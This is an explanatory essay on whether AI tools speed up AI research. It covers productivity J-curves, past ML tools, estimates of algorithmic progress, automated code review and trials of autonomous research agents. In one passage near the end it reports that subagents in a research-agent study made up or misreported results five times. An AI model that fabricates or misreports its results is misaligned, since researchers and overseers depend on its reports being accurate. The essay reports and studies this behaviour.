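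The larger gains came with "unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Materials moved through faster and more reliably. Owners could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Electricity's share of power in US manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year over the same period.

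Owners had good reasons to wait, since it didn't pay to scrap a factory that still worked, and the price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914–1917. The labor market had also changed by the time of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright credit the surge to the combination of electricity and these labor changes, so the case shows that a large gain can be delayed until factories adopt a new layout, but not how much of the gain the layout produced. David (1989) also warned against taking the analogy with computers too literally.

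A research team can change how it works without putting up a new building, so its gains should come much sooner than a factory's. But its tools also change much faster, and a new workflow may become outdated before it has saved as much work as it took to set up.

### When does a rebuild pay off?

Suppose a team gives up 20% of its output for six months to rebuild its workflow around agents, and then works at 1.3 times its old pace. It loses $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ months of ordinary output during the rebuild. Afterwards it gains 0.3 months of output every month, so it needs $1.2/0.3 = 4$ months to make up the loss. In general, if a rebuild takes $d$ months, reduces output by a share $c$ and then raises the pace by a share $g$, the team makes up the lost output $cd/g$ months after the rebuild ends.

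| Months since the start | Current pace | Average pace since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 1.18 |

A survey in month 3 would find that AI makes the team 20% slower. A survey in month 8 would find that AI makes it 30% faster, although the team has still produced less in total than it would have without AI.

Now suppose much better tools arrive at the end of month 8, when the team is still 0.6 months behind. If they make the first rebuild useless, the team drops back to a pace of 0.8 for another six months and is 1.8 months behind by month 14. At a pace of 1.3 after that, it breaks even only in month 20. If it had to start over every eight months, it would average a pace of 0.93 and never break even. It would do better to skip every second generation of tools, because rebuilding once every 16 months would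 raise its average to 1.11.

The second rebuild sets the team back much less if it builds on the first. The team then loses 20% of its improved output during the rebuild, so its pace falls from 1.3 to 1.04, still above its original pace. If the new workflow is again 1.3 times as fast as the one it replaces, the pace rises to 1.69, and the team breaks even about two weeks after the second rebuild ends.

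So the payoff depends heavily on how much of the old workflow is still useful after the tools change. Good automated tests should remain useful whichever model writes the code, but elaborate instructions that work around one model's weaknesses probably won't.

### AI in American factories

The best modern evidence for a dip comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about technologies such as machine vision and AI-based forecasting. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and another follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth data up to 2021. The surveys predate ChatGPT and today's coding agents.

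McElheran and colleagues scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used and estimated the effect of raising that score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between plants or firms.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, equipment, staff and management | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants that used AI only because they had the expertise | −44% |

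The last figure comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers didn't. The plants that didn't report this obstacle used more AI and were less productive. If expertise affects productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity is due to AI. McElheran and colleagues apply the estimate only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on expertise.

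The direction of this estimate is easier to believe than its size. Managers who name expertise as the obstacle may have thought harder about AI than managers who have never considered it, and they may run better plants for other reasons. One check supports the method. Expertise made no clear difference to AI use among workshops that make small custom orders or among firms with a single plant, and it made no clear difference to their productivity either.

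Other changes suggest that plants were reorganising. Plants that used more AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old had the worst losses. They also dropped management practices such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures, which may explain about half their productivity loss. A research team could make a similar mistake if it stopped reviewing code because agents wrote it.

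The evidence for a recovery is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017, again by one standard deviation, had 0.8% more growth in employment over the next four years and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker. That productivity gain offsets less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures of productivity. The later figure also leaves out firms that didn't survive, which probably makes the effect of AI look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues say they can't identify when the net return becomes positive. Their data fit the first half of a J-curve well, but don't show that the average firm had a net gain by 2021.

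Younger firms did better, and the estimates imply that those less than about 13 years old gained from AI even in the early period, perhaps because they had fewer established routines to disrupt. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is well below that age. AI laboratories may therefore have a small early loss or none, though they differ from young factories in many ways.

### How Anthropic has reorganised its work

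Anthropic has described how its staff changed the way they work. From 2023 they used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. In 2025 they began to use agents that could edit whole files and run code. By mid-2026 these agents could hand hours of work to other agents.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed flat through 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. The chatbot period resembles group drive, because staff added a new tool to an old way of working and output barely changed. But the models also improved greatly over these years, so Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the rise came from reorganising and how much from better models.

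Engineers now mostly direct agents and review their work. One employee said in 2026 that they had started moving work to Claude about a year earlier and had written no code for about five months, which suggests their switch took around seven months. An automated reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged.

The way people specify tasks has changed too. They used to tell Claude how to solve a problem, and now they can often just state the goal. This works best when they also define success in a way a computer can check. In one test of new models, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas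 a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Somebody has to write the tests first, and that work produces no research until later. For many research questions, such as which idea to pursue next, nobody knows how to write such a test.

Anthropic doesn't say how many hours its staff spent reorganising, so we can't tell whether their productivity dipped at first, or by how much. The steady rise in lines of code doesn't rule out a dip, because the total includes code for new internal tools, even when writing them delays experiments. The account is also Anthropic's description of its own product.

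Some losses may also come late, after the gains. One employee noted that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and now ask Claude. This saves time immediately. But if people learned about each other's work through those favours, the company might notice the loss only months later, when two teams duplicate an experiment.

### Delayed gain or no gain?

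Defenders of the J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that the gain is still coming. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam technology took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity in the United States, and growth was slow for about 25 years after the electric motor and the combustion engine. If delays can last that long, no result from an AI laboratory this decade could count against the theory.

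A J-curve prediction can be tested once someone states the initial loss, the length of the rebuild and the expected gain in advance. If the team in the example finishes its rebuild on schedule and is still working at its old pace in month 12, the predicted gain of 30% was wrong. The J-curve also explains a delayed gain only when there was an earlier investment. If people use the tools for a year without changing how they work, and nothing improves, the J-curve is no reason to expect a gain in the second year.

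Any comparison over time is hard to interpret because the models also improve. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's early-2025 trial may have been at the bottom of a J-curve, or their tools may not have been good enough. A later speedup with the same tools would be due to practice and reorganisation, while one that came only after a new model's release would be due mostly to the model. A company could test the J-curve explanation by giving all its teams the same tools and choosing at random which ones get time to reorganise their work first. If the explanation is right, those teams should be ahead after the break-even point.

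Timing can also help distinguish a J-curve from a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues measured the gap between extra code and extra releases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the tools. The team in the example would finish its rebuild in week 26, so they may have measured too early to see the full gain. If so, releases should catch up over the following year even if the tools stay the same. If the gap is just as wide after two years, later stages such as testing and packaging are probably holding releases back.

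Such a test needs tools that stay the same for long enough, but in about three years Anthropic's staff went from using chatbots to using agents that direct other agents. Earlier machine learning tools, such as shared software libraries, changed more slowly and have had much longer to produce gains.

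## How much did earlier tools speed up machine learning research?

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) asked how much more they could gain from new tools. He divided programming into *essential* work, which is deciding what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and *accidental* work, which is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting the program to run on a particular machine. Past tools had removed accidental work, and Brooks pointed out that removing all that remained would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up at least nine tenths of their effort.

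This is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, $1/(1-p)$, with $p = 0.9$. Brooks doubted that accidental work still took 90% of the effort, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

He thought the largest past gain came from high-level languages, which let programmers describe a calculation without spelling out every operation of the machine. He reported that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If they were right, the languages removed at least 80% of the effort. For example, a program that used to take 100 days might now take 20. Even if half of those 20 days were still accidental work, a new tool that eliminated all of it would only double the programmer's speed.

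Brooks also expected little from faster computers, because programmers would still spend most of their day thinking even if their machines were ten times as fast. But a machine learning training run can take days or weeks, so some of the field's most important tools shortened the wait for results.

### From graphics chips to automated design

Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep neural networks by 1989, but the field didn't widely accept the approach until about two decades later. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes the delay mainly to hardware. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, many of which can happen at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, were much better at this than ordinary processors (CPUs). From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software made GPUs much easier to program for other purposes.

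Hooker reports that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. We can't tell from these counts how much faster the second project was, but many more research groups could afford four GPUs. GPUs sped up experiments, but running them remained a bottleneck because researchers used the gain to train larger networks. AlexNet's designers trained it on two gaming GPUs in under a week, and wrote that its size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long they were willing to train it.

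Software frameworks sped up coding. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect its error. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand and then program them, and a mistake could ruin the training without causing an error message. Frameworks such as Theano, from the late 2000s, and later TensorFlow and PyTorch calculate these effects automatically by splitting the calculation into simple steps with known formulas, so a researcher can change a network's design in a few lines of code. Good measurements of the time this saved are hard to find. Once a new design takes an afternoon to program, training and tuning it take up most of the project.

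Shared models let researchers skip some stages. Since 2018, when Google released its language model BERT, anyone has been able to download a trained model and adapt it to a new task with a little extra training. Brooks had already called the growing market for ready-made software the most profound long-run trend in his field, because $n$ users of a program in effect multiply its developers' productivity by $n$. That overstates the gain from BERT if, as seems likely, most people who downloaded it would not have trained a similar model from scratch. Their work depends on what the shared model can do and on how well they can test the adapted version.

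Rented clusters shorten the wait for experiments that can run at the same time. Renting 100 chips for a day costs roughly as much as renting one for 100 days, so a team can get the same results much sooner. But renting doesn't make the calculations cheaper, so the team's budget soon limits how many experiments it can run.

Automated architecture search went further than other early tools by taking over part of the design work. In 2016, two Google researchers built a system that proposed network designs, trained each one briefly and used the scores to propose better ones. It tried 12,800 designs for one image recognition task, using 800 GPUs at a time. The system reduced human design work by using far more compute, so compute became the bottleneck. Later versions cut the compute needed about a thousandfold, but people still designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language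 models.

### How fast did algorithms improve?

Nobody seems to have measured how much these tools sped up research as a whole, so we can look for their effect on algorithmic progress. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image classifiers to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports that the requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

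In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They left out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training.

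Newer estimates use other evidence:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. It uses only openly available models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and then removes the fall in hardware prices.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so it includes later phases of training. It relies on only two families of models to work out how much compute contributes.
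- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one capability scale and compares the compute that different models needed to reach the same level. It calls this method quite unreliable because there are few suitable models.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the cheapest model so far to reach each capability level.

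| Estimate | Yearly improvement in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10× (2× to 400×) |
| MIRI | About 60× |

The larger estimates further down the table don't show that progress has accelerated. Tadepalli reports that a later study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which also looked at images, found a halving time of 9 months instead of 16. Changing the method within one field therefore changes the estimate almost as much as switching from images to language. MIRI's figure may be so high because developers who are catching up can copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models, which is much easier than making the discoveries.

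Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, tools that help researchers collect and filter text could matter more than tools that help them program new designs.

### Did progress speed up when the tools spread?

To test whether the rate of progress had changed, Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the halving times before and after. Progress was much faster after the 2017 split and slightly faster after the others. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though their data were too sparse to rule out a smaller one. The data begin in 2012, when many researchers already had GPUs, so they can't be used to measure the effect of adopting GPUs.

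The 2017 date fits both the spread of frameworks, since TensorFlow and PyTorch had just appeared, and the invention of the transformer, which Google researchers published that year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains since 2012 to particular inventions. They attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two inventions, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. These gains depend on scale, as the section on compute explained. If so few ideas account for most of the trend, a single discovery can change the rate of progress, whatever tools researchers use.

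The savings from small improvements also don't fully multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time, the individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. A tool that helps researchers find twice as many small improvements may therefore produce less than twice as much progress.

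Growth in staff and compute makes the effect of tools even harder to isolate. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the compute used for training doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 4 a year. Suppose experiment compute grew at the same rate, research staff grew by 23% a year, and the labour exponent was 0.55 with σ at 1. Over five years, research effort would have grown by a factor of $1.23^{5 \times 0.55} \times 4^{5 \times 0.45} = 40$. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, discoveries must have become 40 times harder to make. If better tools had also doubled everyone's productivity, discoveries would have become 59 times harder. Nobody measures this difficulty separately, so steady algorithmic progress is consistent with tools having doubled productivity or having had no effect.

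The growth in staff is uncertain. Tadepalli gives 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector, but also cites roughly 140% for total headcount at AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT. With 140%, research effort in the example would have grown about 250-fold instead of 40-fold, a far larger difference than doubling everyone's productivity would make.

So a steady trend doesn't show that the tools had no effect. If discoveries became harder and this slowed research by 20%, tools with a research progress multiplier of 1.25 would exactly offset the slowdown, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. Forecasts that extend the historical rate of progress to estimate what would happen without AI help assume that new tools would keep arriving at a similar rate, because the historical rate already includes their effect.

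Measures of algorithmic progress also exclude, by design, the effect of using more compute. GPUs and rented clusters made larger training runs possible, which may have been the tools' largest contribution. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and the rest to better algorithms. Measures of algorithmic progress can also miss software that lets chips do the same calculations faster. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that these gains look relatively minor, because reductions in training time closely track reductions in the number of calculations.

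### What happened when a games console automated motion sensing

The effect of a tool is easier to isolate when the tool arrives unexpectedly and only some researchers have a use for it. This happened in November 2010, when Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Within a week, a Spanish student published software that let any computer read the sensor's data.

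Before the Kinect, engineers who studied motion used cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000, or worked out depth from flat images. Either way, they had to write complicated programs to clean the data and track movement. The Kinect did much of this automatically. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used its arrival to study what researchers do when a machine takes over part of their work.

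Furman and Teodoridis used publication records from a large engineering database to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after it. One group of researchers had published on motion sensing before the launch, and another did so only afterwards. They matched each group with researchers who didn't work on motion sensing but had similar records up to 2010, including the number of papers and co-authors and the range of subjects.

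| Papers per person per year | Before | After | Matched researchers, before | Matched researchers, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already worked on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.15 | +9% |
| Started after the launch | 1.07 | 1.68 | 1.09 | 1.02 | +65% |

The 9% figure is more trustworthy because that group was defined by what people had done before the launch. The other group is people who took up motion sensing later, and people who write more papers have more chances to do that. If each paper has a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, someone who writes eight papers has a 34% chance of joining the group, and someone who writes two has a 10% chance. The group would therefore look unusually productive after 2010 even if the Kinect had not helped its members. They also published 36% more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis take this as a sign that the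 tool helped all the members' work, but we would also expect it if the members were becoming more productive anyway.

A 9% gain looks small for a device that one researcher called game-changing. If the Kinect's only effect had been to eliminate a task, a gain of that size would mean that the task had taken about 8% of the specialists' time. But they may also have used the saved time to attempt harder projects, which a count of papers would not measure. Weighting papers by citations gives almost the same result for the specialists, so there is no sign that they just published more weak papers.

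The specialists also broadened their research, covering about 8% more topics a year than the matched researchers. The increase was larger among those who had concentrated most on motion sensing. One of them adapted methods from computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. On average the specialists published more, although Furman and Teodoridis had considered that automation might push them out of their field.

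Their paper cites larger effects from other tools. Public collections of biological materials increased research that referred to those materials by 50% to 125%, and easier access to certain laboratory mice increased research that cited them by 22% to 43%. These figures show that more people used the tools, but not that total research increased.

The Kinect was also an unusually favourable case because it was cheap and famous, and researchers hardly had to reorganise their work to use it. They therefore avoided most of the delays described in the last section. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of automation from the effects of price and publicity.

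### Tools change which ideas look promising

Researchers tend to pursue ideas that suit the tools they have. Hooker calls it a *hardware lottery* when an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Until the mid-1990s, for example, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog. These were good for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks, and this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

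Hooker takes a more recent case, capsule networks, from Paul Barham and Michael Isard's 2019 paper *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. Capsule networks were intended to fix weaknesses of standard image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other specialised chips, so a researcher who tested them would get slow, small experiments and might give up on the idea. She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware. Capsule networks may not have been good enough.

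*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for chips that don't exist yet, which creates a market for them. This is easier for popular ideas than for new ones. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and few companies would spend that on an unproven design.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that steering can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that work well with existing machines. The transformer probably benefited from this. It can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas the networks it replaced had to go through them in order. The danger is that researchers neglect approaches that might eventually work better.

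The Kinect results are compatible with this. The sensor led people to study more subjects, but many of them added the same new one, and a field can become more uniform even as each person in it covers a wider range. Among authors new to the database, the share who started with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

Coding agents could also steer research toward common methods if they work best with those methods. Suppose a standard experiment and an unusual one each take 10 days to program, and agents cut this to 1 day for the standard experiment and 5 days for the unusual one. The unusual experiment now takes as much programming time as five standard ones. A laboratory that responded by running mostly standard experiments would measure a large speedup and might not notice that it was exploring fewer new directions.

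### Are tools that do whole tasks different?

Brooks considered AI in 1986 and didn't expect it to bring a tenfold gain. He wrote that the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also agreed with David Parnas that "automatic programming" had usually meant another high-level language, because people still had to specify how to solve the problem.

The best tools no longer remove only accidental work. Anthropic's staff can often give an agent a goal and let it choose the method, so the agent does some of the design and testing that Brooks counted as essential. The amount of accidental work therefore doesn't limit how much agents can speed up programming, though Brooks's arithmetic still applies to the work they can't do.

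He also argued that clients can't fully specify a program until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. With agents, prototypes take much less work to build. In machine learning, though, trying a version often means training a model, so even a prototype can need a lot of compute.

Frameworks are a good precedent for agents that only write code to a researcher's instructions. Frameworks made coding much faster, and the next stage of research then became the bottleneck. Architecture search is the closest precedent for agents that choose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose another. It automated the same cycle in 2016, but it could only combine components that people had listed, and it maximised a score they had chosen. An agent that writes its own code can also invent new components.

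## Can AI also relieve the bottlenecks?

Frameworks helped with only one stage of research, but agents can help with several. The model that writes an experiment's code can also review it, speed up the training software, or suggest what to try next. If agents help enough with these other stages, faster coding won't necessarily move the bottleneck to one of them.

### Reviewing code

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs. Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them if it had checked every change.

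If the tool removes a third of the bugs that people miss, each change brings two thirds as many bugs into the product, so Anthropic could merge 1.5 times as much code without having more incidents. But its engineers each merge about 8 times as much code as in 2024. To keep incidents per engineer constant at that volume, the tool would have to catch seven eighths of the bugs that people miss, unless the code itself had fewer bugs per line. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises. If engineers had to dismiss ten false alarms for every real bug, they might save little time.

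An AI reviewer may do worse on code that an AI wrote than on code that a person wrote. Anthropic says the bugs in its test were ones its engineers had missed in code they wrote themselves. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of careless slips but only 10% of misunderstandings about what the code is for. If people's bugs are half slips and half misunderstandings, the reviewer catches 45% of them. An AI author with the same strengths as the reviewer might rarely make slips, so four fifths of its bugs might be misunderstandings. The reviewer would then catch only 24% of its bugs.

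In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether AI reviewers notice an AI author's faults. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. AI tools and the researchers who had originally studied the questions then reviewed the agents' papers. One of the AI reviewers was a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) that saw only the finished paper.

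The AI reviews raised many of the experts' main criticisms. For example, an expert and an AI review both complained that the character traits in one study looked hand-picked. But the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly graded the two papers "weak reject", while the experts gave one a "reject" and the other a "strong reject". We can't tell from this whether AI reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

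Subagents also made up or misreported results five times in these experiments. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. So an AI can catch at least some of another AI's errors, though deciding which faults are serious enough to make a project fail seems harder.

Automated review shortens the queue only if people then read less. The reviewer from the earlier section can handle 10 changes a day and receives 9.5. If software approved 30% of these changes without her, the average time to approval for the rest would fall from 2 days to 0.3. The company would have to be right about which changes are safe to approve this way.

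Researchers also wait for help when an experiment won't run, and this queue seems to have shrunk. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over those questions. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it makes sense, because agents are good at problems where the result is easy to check, and a researcher can usually see at once whether an experiment runs.

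### Getting more from the same chips

AI can also help with scarce compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. As mentioned earlier, Claude sped up Anthropic's small training program 52-fold. The company warns that this result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a real-world training speedup. It finds comparisons between models, and with a skilled person on the same task, more informative.

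How much faster a program can become depends on how much of the chip's capacity its starting code uses. A program that uses 1% could become 52 times faster by using 52%, while one that already uses half can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues use the second case as an example of a low ceiling. AI companies have a strong incentive to tune the code for their largest training runs, so that code is probably much closer to its ceiling than a test program is.

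Gains in production systems are much smaller. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. That is a lot of hardware at Google's scale, but a 0.7% increase in a laboratory's experiment compute would speed up its research by at most 0.7%.

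AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small routine that runs on the chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports an average gain of 23%. The effect on the whole training run depends on how much of the time the kernel takes. Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast would shorten the run by 0.9% if it took 5% of the time, and by about 9% if it took half.

Companies with less experience training large models may have more to gain. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's original code may have had more room for improvement than Google's. But Google sells AlphaEvolve as a service, so it has reason to choose an impressive example.

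Even modest reductions in the compute each experiment needs matter if compute is the main constraint. Suppose AI has quadrupled a laboratory's research labour and also cuts the compute needed per experiment by a fifth, so that the same chips can run 1.25 times as many experiments. In the production function from the section on compute, with a weight of 0.55 on labour, the cut raises the research progress multiplier from 2.14 to 2.37 if σ is 1, and from 1.22 to 1.52 if σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.2, the cut adds more to the multiplier than the fourfold increase in labour did.

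AI could also save compute by predicting from small experiments what will work at full size. In the earlier example, a company can test only four of its 60 candidate ideas at large scale. If AI raised the correlation between the small-test results and the ideas' true value from 0.5 to 0.7, the chosen four would be about 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical idea instead of 0.9, with the same compute spent on large tests.

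Nobody seems to have shown AI making an improvement like this. As the first section mentioned, AI systems sometimes pick the better of two ideas more accurately than experts do, but that doesn't mean they can predict whether a result will hold at a much larger scale. Anthropic's agents, which did well on the problem of weak models supervising stronger ones, used about $18,000 of compute to find a method that didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A few failures of this kind could cost a company more in large runs than it saved on small ones.

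### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic says that staff who work with its models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. AI could relieve this bottleneck if it had good research taste.

Anthropic's best evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which its models suggested a next step at points where a researcher had taken a detour. The share of cases in which the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

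Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Two equally good researchers would each make some better and some worse choices. If we look only at decisions where the first researcher's choice was among the worst fifth of what either would suggest, the second researcher's choice will be better 90% of the time on average. So a model could reach 51% or 64% on such moments and still have worse judgement than the researcher overall.

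The models' win rate of only about 20% at moments when the researcher had chosen well gives a better idea of the size of this effect. Suppose these two sets of moments represent all the decisions researchers make, and a share $b$ of them are detours. The model's suggestion would then be better in a share

$$0.64\,b + 0.20\,(1-b)$$

of cases. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, that comes to 24%. The model would win half the time only if they went wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions. Real decisions include many that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so this is only a rough guide.

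The judging may also favour the model. Another copy of Claude compared the two choices after seeing how the session turned out. It could see what went wrong with the researcher's idea, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it couldn't see problems that would only have appeared in practice. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the selection and the judging presumably affected both models in much the same way.

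### Research without a scoring rule

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could make all these decisions over a whole project. Their two research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the structure of the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

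For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional GPU credits. It could search the web, start subagents, and send drafts to AI reviewers. Each original paper's authors helped set a compute budget they thought was enough for the question, and at least one of them graded the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. They repaired crashing GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

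The research itself failed, and the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The experts thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up too soon. The agent in the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that methods of this kind don't work.

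Quick tests are especially harmful when an agent never retries an idea that failed. If a quick test misses a real effect half the time, such an agent will lose half of its good ideas. These agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so they dropped those first. When AI reviewers criticised the results, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study. More money would probably not have helped, because neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget.

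Similar problems occurred in one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one it chose.

The study is small, and its results could partly reflect how Kirgis and colleagues set it up. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The connecting software had to be reset 14 times in one project and 5 times in the other, which erased some of the agents' memory of the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. But the scores were so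 low that bias seems unlikely to explain them entirely.

The agents also worked alone, whereas staff at AI companies can step in. OpenAI's data suggest that staff often need to. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. These figures come from an automated classifier and exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

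Intervening can still save a researcher a lot of time. If a researcher spends half an hour steering an agent through a task that would have taken her 6 hours, she finishes 12 times as much of that work per hour of her own time. The number of interventions matters less than whether she notices that one is needed. Someone who had looked at the persona project after 5 hours might have needed only a few minutes to send the agent back to its other hypotheses, but only if she knew enough about the subject to see that it was settling on one too early.

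Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, even by August 2026. This share may understate the agents' influence on plans, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the work has no clear score. Anthropic argues that large breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents could contribute a lot without much research taste, as long as they can keep finding improvements.

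### Speeding up code that people have already tuned

The *NanoGPT speedrun* tests whether AI can relieve the bottlenecks. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants made 82 improvements that cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a speedup of about 33 times.

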